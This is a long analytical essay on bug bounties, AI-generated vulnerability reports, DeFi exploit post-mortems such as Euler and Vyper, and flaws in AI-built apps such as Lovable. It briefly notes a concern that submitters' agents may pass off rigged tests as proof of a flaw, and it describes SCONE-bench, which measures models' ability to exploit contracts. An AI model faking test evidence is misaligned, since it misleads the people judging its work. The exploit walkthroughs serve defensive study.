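A count of reports doesn't show who or what wrote them. Intigriti, another bounty platform, knows that the number of first-time submitters has jumped since September 2025 and that newcomers send more reports in their first 30 days than they did a year earlier, but it only infers that AI has made it easier to start. Lee is less careful, labelling January 2026 the "human-only submission era" and dating the AI-driven reports from February. The curl team had already decided by then to stop paying for reports because of AI-generated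 ones, so the change can't have been that sudden.

The growth in reports causes two separate problems. The first is that false reports waste reviewers' time, which was curl's main complaint. Google made the same complaint when it stopped accepting reports on products through its open-source bounty in the autumn. *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid.

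Even valid reports cause trouble when they arrive faster than a project can fix the flaws. Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 25 valid reports a month. After six months, it has 90 confirmed flaws waiting to be fixed. At least one outsider knows about each of them, and others with similar tools may find them too. Larger bounties would lengthen the queue. The money would do more good if spent on repairs, as HackerOne seems to have recognised when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty.

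A duplicate report gives the owner nothing new to fix, but it shows how easy the flaw is to find. If 20 people report the same flaw in a week, the owner should assume that a thief could find it too, and should repair it before other flaws.

At Firedancer, the two problems reinforced each other. 吳 writes that the queue of unread reports reached 299 during the contest, and that sorting through invalid ones delayed repairs to important flaws.

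### Sorting more cheaply

The obvious way to handle machine-written reports is to sort them with AI. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company built an agent that sorts reports for $2 each. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, so sorting them all this way would cost about $2,800.

The agent agrees with Elastic's human reviewers 85% of the time, but that doesn't show how well it catches real flaws. If only 10% of reports were valid, a program that rejected every report would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time and miss every real flaw. The most useful figure is the share of valid reports that the agent rejects, because missing one critical flaw can cost more than years of sorting reports.

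HackerOne uses agents only for the clearest cases, such as spam and duplicates. According to Lee, agents process close to half of all reports and are at least as accurate as people on these simpler decisions. If the total is 2.3 times last year's and agents handle half, people handle about 1.15 times as many reports as before. Automation has therefore absorbed nearly all of the growth, although people are left with the harder reports. A researcher can get a person to review an automatically closed report by commenting on it. HackerOne says that in October it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

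Other remedies limit who can submit and what they can send. HackerOne now checks people's identity before they can submit to a bounty programme, which makes it harder to return under a new name after a suspension. It also lets clients set minimum standards and limit the number of reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Mozilla raised the standard of quality and novelty for Firefox browser reports (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026). Firedancer limits reports to 3,000 characters because models tend to write at length.

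When a bounty program requires a working demonstration, submitters have to filter out some of the bad reports themselves. The Ethereum Foundation requires most reports to show the flaw from start to finish on a small private copy of the network. It doesn't accept a unit test alone, or a demonstration that starts from an impossible situation, such as a network with no operators. These rules make it harder for an agent to pass off a rigged test as proof, a concern zkSecurity raised. The Foundation has also written its instructions in a form meant for AI agents, so that a submitter's agent can reject a bad report before anyone sends it.

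### When a careless report pays

In October, Jump Crypto began charging for bug reports on Firedancer. Each report costs 1 SOL, the currency of Solana, which 吳 values at about $100. The system "burns" the coin, or permanently removes it from circulation, so Jump doesn't keep it and the researcher doesn't get it back, even if the report is valid. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at Jump, explained that AI had made it cheap to look for bugs but that judging them was still expensive. The Ethereum Foundation also requires a small burn of ether to accept a report, and warns on its submission form that replies may be slow because of a large increase in reports.

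To see the case for a charge, suppose a bounty pays $2,000. One person spends $1 to have a model write a report and submits it unread, with a 1% chance that it is valid. Another does $300 worth of work and has a 30% chance of submitting a valid one. The charge in the last row is $73, somewhat less than 吳's figure for 1 SOL.

| | Careless report | Careful report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $20 | $600 |
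| Cost of preparing it | $1 | $300 |
| Expected profit without a charge | $19 | $300 |
| Expected profit with a $73 charge | −$54 | $227 |

Without the charge, sending 1,000 careless reports would earn about $19,000. If the owner needs half an hour to judge each one, finding the ten valid reports takes 500 hours. With the charge, the sender would lose $54,000 on the same 1,000 reports, while careful work would still be profitable.

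In general, a report is worth sending if

chance that it is valid > (cost of preparing it + charge) / reward

For the careless report, that threshold is 74 / 2,000, or 3.7%, but it falls as the reward rises. Firedancer offers up to $300,000 for a critical flaw in Solana's new voting system, and a $1 report aimed at that reward is worth sending if it has more than about a 0.025% chance of success. A flat charge therefore discourages careless reports of small flaws but does little to discourage reports that have a tiny chance of earning the largest rewards. A programme could charge more for reports submitted at a higher severity, which would also discourage exaggeration.

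Duplicates weaken the case for a charge. Suppose only the first report of a flaw earns a reward, and others have already reported half of the valid flaws that the careful researcher finds. The expected reward drops from $600 to $300, which only just covers the work, and the charge turns that into a loss of $73. The researcher may simply have been slower than someone else's agent. Firedancer's charge applies to duplicates, but Jump also doubled its standard rewards until 20 November. In the example, doubling the reward to $4,000 raises the careful researcher's profit to $227, while the careless report still loses $34 even if nobody else has sent the same one.

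A refundable deposit would be easier on careful researchers. If researchers got the $73 back whenever a report was valid, a careful one would earn $249 per report instead of $227, and a careless one would still lose $53. But a refund gives people something else to argue about, and if the owner keeps the lost deposits, the owner profits from rejecting reports. Burning the lost deposits removes that incentive.

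Even a modest charge can keep out people whose reports an owner would want. For a student, or a researcher in a poor country, $100 may be a lot to risk on someone else's judgement. Someone who notices a flaw by accident may not own any SOL and may not bother to buy some just to report it. Identity checks can put off people who value their privacy. These losses are harder to measure than the drop in bad reports, because an owner can't tell how many good reports were never sent. Programmes could reduce these losses by waiving the charge for anyone with a record of valid reports and letting newcomers send one free report a month, with identity checks to prevent abuse.

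### Bounties for model-written code

One clear advantage of bounties for model-written code is that the searchers don't need to know who wrote it and don't all search in the same way. That advantage shrinks if most of them run the same few models. Lee says programmes with public code get more duplicate reports because several researchers point AI scanners at the same files, and contract code is nearly always public. A hundred such reports may amount to only a handful of independent searches.

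Bounties also depend on the owner being able to understand a report and fix the flaw. Someone who launched a contract without reading it may be unable to tell a real flaw from a convincing false one. A model can help the owner understand the report and fix the code, but if the flaw is in a business rule, the owner still has to say what the rule should have been. Without a written specification, the owner can dismiss a valid report by claiming the code works as intended, and the researcher has no way to prove otherwise.

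#### Small programs

Models make it easy to launch many small programs, and bounties work badly for those. The scan by Xiao and colleagues cost $3,476 and found two flaws worth $3,694, which would have left a thief a profit of $218. A white hat who received 10% of the money at risk would have earned about $369 and lost about $3,107 overall, even if both owners had offered bounties and paid at once.

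Offering a larger percentage doesn't solve this. The white hat would need about 94% of the money at risk to cover the cost of the search, so the owner would gain almost nothing by paying. These owners are better off running their own scan before launch. A standing bounty becomes worthwhile once a contract holds enough money to attract someone who will do more than run such a scan.

For smaller contracts, somebody else would have to pay for the search. The Internet Bug Bounty is a useful precedent because it collected money from companies that depended on the same free software. A similar fund could collect from the organisation behind a blockchain, from insurers, or from the websites that host contracts and take a fee from them. Companies that sell coding models could also contribute, because a list of flaws in their models' code would help them improve the next version. They may be reluctant,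 since paying for such flaws could look like accepting responsibility for them, and nobody can easily prove which model wrote a contract. A fund would also need to spend much more than 20% on repairs, because many owners of small programs couldn't fix the flaws themselves.

#### Flaws a cheap scan would find

The best way for owners to avoid paying $2,000 for a flaw they could have found for a dollar is to run the scan first and fix what it finds. If they can't fix everything before opening the bounty, they can list the remaining flaws as known issues that don't qualify for a reward. Publishing that list would help thieves, but owners can publish only its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and reveal the list later if there is a dispute. This would satisfy rules like the one Immunefi applies to Firedancer, which requires the owner to prove that a flaw was already known.

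Refusing payment just because a scan could have found the flaw would be a mistake. Models give different results from one run to the next, so a flaw that the researcher's scan found may not have appeared in the owner's. Almost any flaw also looks easy to find once somebody has explained it, and owners would be tempted to use this excuse often. Researchers would then stop reporting the easy flaws, which are the ones thieves are most likely to find. An owner who has no dated record of finding the flaw before the report should pay for it.

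#### One flaw in many programs

Bounty programmes commonly pay once for several bugs with the same root cause, which makes sense when one repair fixes them all. This rule is less suitable when a model has put the same flaw into many programs with different owners, because each owner has to make a separate repair.

In the earlier example, 1,000 contracts hold $10,000 each and share a flaw. The 10% rule would justify a reward of $1 million, or $1,000 from each owner. If only 50 of the owners offer bounties, the finder has to write 50 reports to collect $50,000, and a charge of $100 per report would take $5,000 of that. The other 950 owners pay nothing and may never hear about the flaw. The first public repair could also reveal the flaw to thieves while the other 999 contracts are still exposed.

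A shared fund could handle this better by accepting one report for the whole group of contracts and keeping it private while somebody searches for the others. It could pay the finder part of the reward for discovering the flaw and the rest as owners confirm that their contracts are affected and repair them. That would reward the tedious work of tracing copies, which an ordinary bounty doesn't pay for. The fund should still cap the total and pay only for copies that put real money at risk. Otherwise, someone could deploy hundreds of faulty contracts and claim a reward for finding them.

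## What public accounts of failures teach, and to whom

When a thief exploits a flaw that every check missed, the blockchain keeps a record of each call the thief made and the code that ran. Outsiders can use this record to work out what went wrong, often before the victims have explained anything. A programmer who reads the resulting account may avoid the same mistake for years, but a model will do so only if somebody includes the lesson in its training data or context.

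### From a theft to a test

Investigators begin with the trace, a list of every call and payment inside a transaction. They look for a step that should have been impossible, then for the code that allowed it, sometimes after decompiling the contract. In July 2023, thieves emptied several trading pools whose contracts were written in Vyper, an alternative to Solidity. The contracts had reentrancy locks, yet a bot had re-entered one of them. Chen recalls in *Vyper hack timeline* that, in the decompiled code, the function for adding money kept its lock in storage slot 0 and the function for removing money kept its lock in slot 2. Each lock therefore blocked re-entry into its own function but not into the other. The programmers had specified a single shared lock, but a bug in the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) had created two separate ones.

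Somebody then writes a script that repeats the theft on a private copy of the blockchain, set to the moment before the attack. If the explanation is wrong, the script won't get the money. A community called DeFiHackLabs had collected more than 620 of these scripts by April 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026). Writing them by hand is slow, so Su, Wu and colleagues built a program that picks out the relevant part of a trace, translates it into readable pseudocode and writes the script from that. They tested it on 321 real attacks from a 20-month period (*From Transactions to Exploits*, 2026).

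Developers can rerun an attack script against their repaired contract to see whether the attack still works. A good detection rule should also catch variations that nobody has tried yet.

Attackers can use the archive too. Xiao and colleagues used DeFiHackLabs' scripts, which were collected to teach people, to build SCONE-bench, a test of how well models can steal. But the exploits were already public, and defenders practise on the same material. Students at Guild Audits, a training programme, replay old hacks and have reported more than 110 flaws on contest and bounty platforms.

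### The Euler case

Euler was a lending platform with several audits and a $1 million bug bounty. In 2022 a white hat reported a first-depositor flaw through the bounty. Every earlier auditor had missed the flaw, which is related to the share-vault attack. The developers' repair didn't work for some existing markets, so they added a function called `donateToReserves`, which let users give their deposits to the platform. According to Euler Labs, the most recent auditor reviewed the repair before it went live in July 2022. That auditor also insured the platform, so it had money at stake.

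The new function didn't check whether donors could still cover their debts afterwards. One person could make an account insolvent by donating from it, then use a second account to take over the debt and buy the collateral at the discount Euler offered. The missing check looks harmless if you assume nobody would want to donate themselves into insolvency.

Euler let users enlarge a position by creating collateral and debt together. Suppose the discount is 20% and the attacker starts with a flash loan of 30 units.

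| Step | Borrower's collateral | Borrower's debt | Liquidator's collateral | Liquidator's debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 370 of each | 400 | 370 | 0 | 0 |
| Donate 100 | 300 | 370 | 0 | 0 |
| Liquidate | 0 | 130 | 300 | 240 |

The liquidator's account uses 240 of its collateral to cancel the debt and withdraws the other 60. The attacker repays the loan of 30 and keeps 30. The borrower's account still owes 130 and has no collateral. The donated 100 covers most of that debt, and the other depositors lose the remaining 30.

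On 13 March 2023 a thief used this method to take about $197 million. Researchers began examining the attack within minutes of its detection and soon found the missing check. A trading bot had copied the thief's first transaction and run the copy before the original, taking about $8.8 million, but the copied code could send money only to an address the thief had written into it. The bot's owner apologised publicly.

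Euler's team demanded 90% of the money back within 24 hours, and said it would otherwise offer a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. The thief refunded one victim, sent some ether to an address that the US Treasury links to North Korean hackers, and on 18 March returned less than 3% of the total. A much larger payment of 51,000 ether followed a week later, and the last of the money arrived on 3 April. By then, a rise in the price of ether had increased the value of the returned assets to about $240 million.

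Euler Labs published its full account about ten months after the theft but deliberately left out the techniques it had used to pressure the thief. Other teams can therefore learn a lot from the coding error but little from the recovery. The recovery was also partly luck, since the thief was inexperienced and frightened.

The public record does show who had reviewed the function. According to CryptoPotato, Omniscia, one of Euler's auditors, said in its post-mortem that the feature was outside the scope of its audits and that another firm had reviewed it. The audit firm Sherlock agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim for the missed flaw, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). That was about 2% of the loss. Beyer groups Euler with cases in which the exploited code differed from the audited code, but this history doesn't support that.

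The advice people drew from the theft ranged from specific to general. Hacken pointed out that Euler's tests never covered donating after borrowing, so one extra test could have exposed the flaw. A programmer, anajuliabit, published a replay of the attack with the invariant that no action may leave an account with more debt than its risk-adjusted assets can cover. Checking this invariant would also catch the same mistake in functions added later. Veridise, an audit firm, recommends listing every public function that can change a balance and confirming that each one checks solvency before it finishes. An auditor can do that for any lending platform without knowing about donations.

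After losing $197 million, Euler's developers considered relaunching a patched version but built a new platform instead (DL News). The new platform had 29 audit reports, and a $1.25 million contest found no serious bugs, according to Cointelegraph's *Euler announces 29 audit reports after $4M spent to shore up security*. This was a sensible response to the loss, but it is harder to tell whether anyone else changed their habits.

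### Whether the field has learned

Reentrancy should be the best test of whether developers learn from public accounts of failures, because they have had accounts of it since 2016. Beyer reports that it fell from about 6% of 2,526 audit findings in 2022 to about 3% of 6,504 in 2025. The number of reentrancy findings therefore rose, from roughly 150 to 195, and their share fell because auditors published far more findings of other kinds.

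The percentages are also hard to reconcile. Reentrancy makes up 491 findings over the whole period, or 2.1%, a lower share than in either year. Subtracting those two years' reentrancy findings (150 and 195) leaves about 146 among the other 14,800 findings, or 1%. Either the share dropped to around 1% after 2022 and then tripled, or the findings were sorted inconsistently. Beyer acknowledges that reclassification explains much of a similar fall in logic errors.

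Even a real decline could have several causes. Programmers may have learned to update records before paying, they may have copied a lock from a shared library without learning anything, or an analyser may have caught the mistake before the audit. The share of findings about price oracles rose from about 2% to between 6% and 7%, either because developers made more oracle mistakes or because auditors had learned to look for them. Since learning can lower or raise a flaw's share of audit findings, that share is a poor measure of learning. Researchers would do better to count how often a flaw appears in new contracts before anyone has reviewed them.

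Known flaws still cost money. Beyer counts 14 reentrancy thefts worth $256 million between 2022 and early 2026. zkSecurity describes two live systems that used the same kind of cryptographic proof and had the same mistake in its setup. White hats rescued about $1.5 million from one, and someone drained 5 ether from the other. A model given a simple prompt finds this mistake immediately, but audits usually don't cover the setup. In May 2026, THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost $10.8 million to a vulnerability that specialists already knew about.

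### How a lesson reaches a model

Someone who worked on Euler will probably never forget to check solvency, and will take that knowledge to their next job. Most other developers have to learn this by reading. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) at OpenZeppelin help them by compiling a yearly review of exploits and of bugs from audits, contests and bounties.

A model keeps no memory of a flaw it helped repair, so the lesson has to reach the model, or the code it writes, some other way.

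| Where somebody puts the lesson | What it can affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A project's instructions | New code in that project | The model may not follow them |
| A test or analyser rule | Every change in projects that run it | It misses anything the rule doesn't describe |
| A shared library | Projects that install the new version | Contracts already deployed keep the old one |
| The training of the next model | Code that model writes for anyone | Developers can't easily tell whether it worked |

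Training has by far the widest reach. Suppose a model writes 10,000 lending contracts a year and makes Euler's mistake in 2% of them, or 200. If a correction in training halves that rate, it prevents 100 flawed contracts a year, even if none of the developers has heard of Euler. The correction does not change contracts already on the blockchain. Flawed programs also far outnumber post-mortems in public code, and a model may learn from both.

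A model can write a flaw that it is able to recognize. Sun and colleagues found that agents could usually identify the memory error they had just written. When the researchers instead asked the agents to explain their choices, the agents attributed the faulty choice to following similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, but this one fits the experiment, in which agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style. For flaws like these, a separate review step may help more than adding another post-mortem to the training data.

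Reports conflict on whether newer models write safer code. Sun and colleagues cite benchmarks in which newer generations write fewer vulnerabilities. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of model-written samples failed and newer, larger models did no better. Those tests used different models and tasks, and neither shows what effect publicity has. Despite the attention reentrancy has received since The DAO hack, it was still the largest named category of warnings in the contracts that Do and colleagues collected. Most warnings in that study were minor, however.

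A direct test would compare how often two models make the same mistake, one trained before the flaw became public and one trained afterwards. It would also track a similar flaw that got no publicity, to measure general improvement. Suppose the publicized flaw fell from 30 in 100 attempts to 10, and the unpublicized one fell from 30 to 25. General improvement would explain about 5 points of the 20-point drop, and publicity might explain the other 15. I haven't found anyone who has run this test on smart contracts.

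### Recording which model wrote the code

A company that wants to correct its model needs to know which public failures the model helped cause. Researchers at Georgia Tech built the Vibe Security Radar for this purpose. It takes published vulnerabilities, searches each project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, and looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical. The radar found about 18 in the second half of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026.

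Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, or 0.17%. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and it is hard to trace a flaw's origin without one. Among advisories with a fix, the share is about 0.7%. The true figure is probably higher, since the radar can't detect a model if someone has removed its markers. The increase in 2026 could come from more flaws, more use of the tools or clearer signatures.

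Those signatures also make comparisons between tools unreliable. Georgia Tech's researchers mostly detect Claude Code and Copilot, partly because these leave the clearest traces. But *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found Copilot nearly invisible in commit histories. Copilot may leave a signature when it works as an agent but not when it only completes a programmer's lines. A company that labels its model's work will appear to cause more vulnerabilities than one that doesn't. The census recommends a standard label for AI involvement in every commit, which would reduce that problem if most tools adopted it.

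Some researchers try to recognise model-written code without labels. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined several automatic detectors and found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. This would be good evidence of shared flaws if the detection is reliable. However, their benchmark compared new model output with human code from 2008 to 2010, so a detector could do well by recognising modern programming habits, and then mistake a careful person's recent work for a model's.

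A label like the one at Moonwell only shows that a model took part. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agents in the commits that security advisories refer to, therefore uses the term "candidate AI-associated remediation" and doesn't treat the label as proof of authorship. If the team kept the details, a post-mortem could add the model's version, the prompt, which lines the model wrote, and who read them before launch. With those details, the model's vendor could try to reproduce the mistake and check whether its next model still makes it.

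### When publishing a flaw exposes other programs

Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner privately, the owner repairs the program, and they publish the details afterwards. This works well if one owner can make the repair, but it is much harder if hundreds of contracts share a flaw and nobody can change them.

The Vyper thefts show how quickly secrecy can fail. The compiler's developers had fixed the bug in November 2021 without realising what it meant for contracts already in use. After the first pool lost $11 million, a group of researchers identified the vulnerable versions in just over two hours. They kept the cause quiet while they searched for other pools, but rumours spread, and they published the list of affected versions that afternoon. About three hours later they had two working exploits for rescuing the money in a large pool.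 Five minutes after one researcher shared the second exploit, somebody else emptied the pool.

Chen, who took part, thinks another half hour could have saved $18 million. The thief's method looked different from the group's, so their code probably didn't leak. Chen complains that an audit firm gets publicity for being the first to explain a hack but faces no penalty if its explanation helps the next thief. At one pool, a trader's bot got ahead of thieves, and the bot's owner returned $5.4 million, Fortune (2023) reported.

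Private warnings are hard to keep private when a flaw has many owners. If each owner has an independent 1% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^*n*

for *n* owners. That is about 10% for 10 owners, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. Warning the contracts with the most money first would help, since the first ten might hold most of what is at risk.

In the Vyper case, rescuers could look for contracts built with a particular compiler version. If a coding model introduced the flaw, they would have to search for the faulty pattern itself. Hanqing Zhao, who works on Georgia Tech's radar, points out that an attacker who finds one such pattern can scan thousands of repositories for it. Defenders can run the same scan, preferably before anyone publishes the pattern.

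### Rescuing money during an attack

A victim who needs immediate help can message SEAL 911, a free emergency line that the non-profit Security Alliance (SEAL) runs on Telegram. Volunteers try to identify the flaw, stop the losses and trace the money. SEAL handled more than 1,800 requests in 2025 and ran over 125 "war rooms" for live incidents, according to *Crypto security group SEAL handles surge in exploits in 2025* (Mahasenan, 2026).

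Sometimes the only way to protect the money is to take it before a thief does. The rescuer then uses the same exploit as the thief and could face the same legal charges. During the theft of more than $190 million from the bridge Nomad in 2022, white-hat hackers stood by for hours because they had no legal protection. *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* describes the agreement that Security Alliance (SEAL) wrote in response. A protocol publishes the agreement in advance, and anyone who follows its terms may carry out a rescue.

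| Question | Usual term |
|---|---|
| When may a rescuer act? | Only when an exploit is under way or imminent |
| What may they take? | Only assets that the protocol has listed |
| When must they make contact? | Within 6 hours of securing the assets |
| When must they return the money? | Within 72 hours |
| What do they earn? | 10% of the money recovered, up to $1 million |
| Who gets no protection? | Anyone who started the attack |

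The usual reward limit is $1 million, but Lido, a service for earning rewards on ether, allows up to $2 million, so a $15 million rescue there could earn $1.5 million. SEAL advises protocols not to pay more for a rescue than for a bug report. Otherwise, someone who finds a flaw could start an attack from one account and "rescue" the money with another. The agreement excludes that person, but proving that one person controls both accounts could be difficult.

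Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* has a strict rule about active exploits. If people are reading it in order to respond to an attack, it tells them to stop, because anyone with time to read it has time to report the flaw. In practice, the rule suits bots that copy a thief's transaction within seconds. The bot at Euler shows that speed isn't enough, since a rescue bot also has to send the money to the right place.

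As of 2026, 29 protocols with more than $20 billion in assets had adopted the agreement, according to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor*. A legal defence fund can help rescuers whom a protocol sues anyway. Even if a protocol gives up its own claims, it can't promise that a public prosecutor won't charge the rescuers.

### When nobody answers

The two unknown flaws from the SCONE scan were in contracts far from this well-organised part of the field. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of the contract with the faulty reward calculator, using the contact details in its source code, and got no reply. An attacker could have made about $2,500 at that point, and nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held the most money. While the researchers were discussing a rescue with SEAL, an anonymous white hat recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

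The other contract, with the unprotected fees, belonged to a service for launching tokens, and the researchers found no way to contact its developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

We can't tell from these two cases how often rescuers win. But in both, someone outside the project independently found the same flaw, so keeping quiet would not have protected the money for long. Safe Harbor probably wouldn't have helped either, because no attack was under way when the agent found the flaws, and a developer who leaves no contact details is unlikely to have adopted a rescue agreement.

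That leaves a finder with poor choices. A public warning would reach thieves as well as users. Taking the money for safekeeping risks prosecution over a contract that may hold only $1,000. Waiting is legal and safe for the finder but leaves the users at risk.

Owners can avoid much of this by preparing before launch. A contract can include an emergency contact and an address for rescued money, and SEAL estimates that adopting Safe Harbor takes less than an hour. Coding tools and token-launch sites could ask for these details before deploying a contract. Someone would still have to read the messages, and a person who launches many contracts quickly may not keep track of them all.

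## Financial software outside blockchains

Anyone could have run the SCONE scan, because the code that runs on a blockchain is public. Banks keep their code private, and an outsider who tests it without permission may be breaking the law. But a bank can often stop a bad payment or recover the money, which a contract's owner can rarely do. These differences determine which checks developed for contracts would also work for payment services, bank systems, trading programs and the small commercial applications that people now build with AI models.

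### Six conditions

| Condition | A typical smart contract | Software outside blockchains | Check that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the code? | Yes, at least in compiled form | Only the part that runs in their browser or phone | Audit contests |
| May they test it? | Yes, on a private copy | Usually only with the owner's permission | Bug bounties |
| Does a flaw yield money directly? | Often | Sometimes in payments, seldom in trading | Rewards based on the money at risk |
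| Can anyone reverse a transfer? | Rarely | Often for cards, sometimes for bank transfers | Monitoring after launch |
| How fast can the owner deploy a fix? | From minutes to never | Often within hours | Private reporting of flaws |
| Who pays for losses? | Mostly the users | Often the firm | Audits that the firm pays for |

Contests depend most on public code. A bank could invite a few dozen researchers to read its code under a confidentiality agreement, but that would be more like a large audit than like the Firedancer contest, in which a crowd of strangers searched the code.

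Bounties can work on private code if the owner allows testing. Researchers can test attacks on a smart contract using a private copy of the blockchain, but a bank's server has no public copy, and breaking into it is a crime in most countries. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge researchers who act in good faith, but a company can still sue them. A bank that opens a bounty offers researchers legal permission as well as money. Bounties also depend on someone acting on the reports. In 2026 Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions, closed a bounty report without escalating it, and the flaw stayed open for 48 days, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

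Bounties are also harder to price outside blockchains. The reward is usually set at 10% of the amount at risk, but that amount isn't known for a leaked list of bank customers. A trading error can cost a firm hundreds of millions without giving a thief any way to collect the money, so researchers can't prove the flaw by showing that they could steal the funds.

A payment firm that can cancel suspicious card payments and fix its code the same day can wait until after launch to catch some flaws that a smart contract's owner has to catch beforehand. But completed stock trades normally stand, and a bank transfer is hard to recover once the recipient has withdrawn the money.

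The law also moves many losses from customers to firms. In the EU, a payment provider must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In the US, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days is liable for at most $50. Banks therefore have a financial reason to pay for code reviews, even if customers never see them. Users of a smart contract usually bear the loss unless the project decides to compensate them, as Moonwell did.

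### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody stole anything, and people had written all the code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, explains the loss.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

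In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When the programme began, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders with no counter to stop it. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

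An audit could have correctly approved the new code, because it worked wherever Knight installed it. The mistake was that one machine had a different version from the one Knight meant to run. Outsiders can check for such a difference on a blockchain, but here only Knight's staff could, and no written procedure required a second person to check. A bounty would not have helped, because the faulty server was private and outsiders could not have used the flaw to direct the money to themselves.

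Cheaper checks would have worked. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had the job of reading them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit that Knight hadn't connected to the router. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. If the total grew steadily, it rose by

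$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. It wouldn't have needed to know anything about Power Peg.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC it never asked whether its other systems could send bad orders.

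### Failures in model-written software

The best-documented case of a model's mistake exposing payment data is Jerry's Store, a criminal business that checked whether stolen payment cards still worked. Its operators built their site with the coding tool Cursor. They asked for a page of statistics without mentioning a password, and Cursor created a web directory that anyone could open without one. This exposed 345,000 cards, more than 145,000 of them valid. Hackread's *Misconfigured Server Run by Hackers Leaks 345,000 Stolen Credit Cards* reports that researchers at Cybernews found the server on 16 April 2026 and read the operators' chat history, which shows the request and Cursor's response. Paganini (2026), in *Carding service Jerry's Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards*, gives Cybernews' estimate that the valid cards would sell for $1 million to $2.6 million.

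The Lovable case of 2025 involved many more programs. Most websites put a server between the visitor's browser and the database, and the server decides which requests to allow. Lovable's applications let the browser contact the database directly, using a key that every visitor can see. The data is protected only by "row-level security" rules, which set who may read or change each row of a table. Suppose a shop's table looks like this:

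| Customer | Payment status |
|---|---|
| Ana | paid |
| Ben | pending |

If the table has no rule, any visitor can read every row and may be able to change them too. The obvious rule, that customers may read and change only their own row, stops Ben from seeing Ana's row but still lets him change his own status to "paid". The shop needs a rule that only a confirmation from the payment company can change the status column, and a short request for a shop is unlikely to include this.

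Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes a March 2025 scan of 1,645 Lovable projects that found inadequate rules in 170 (10.3%). The scan covered only home pages, so it would have missed flaws behind a login. The projects came from a showcase and weren't a random sample. The exposed tables included users, subscriptions and transactions. In May, Palmer tested Linkable, a site that charged $2 and was maintained by a Lovable employee. Palmer removed the part of the request that identified the user and could then add a record marked "paid" without paying.

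Lovable had meanwhile introduced a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any rule, so the rule that lets Ben mark his own order as paid would have passed. In the technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) recommends keeping payment details in a separate table with its own rules.

Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir had also publicly demonstrated the flaw in April. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the official entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Lovable's model generated the applications, but the record doesn't show whether the model, a default setting or the customer was to blame for each missing rule.

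Larger scans since then have found similar exposures, with weaker evidence about the cause. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access reports 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable and three similar services, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive company data. Axios confirmed that one item exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Two of the companies behind these services replied that customers can choose to make an application public. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* adds that some of the data may be invented for testing, although owners confirmed a real exposure in a few dozen cases. In November the security firm Claroc found more than 35,000 business applications built with Grok that anyone could open without logging in, according to PYMNTS's *35,000 Exposed Grok Apps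 Reveal Vibe Coding's Hidden Cost* (2026). In many of these cases, the code may have been fine and the owner may have published something private.

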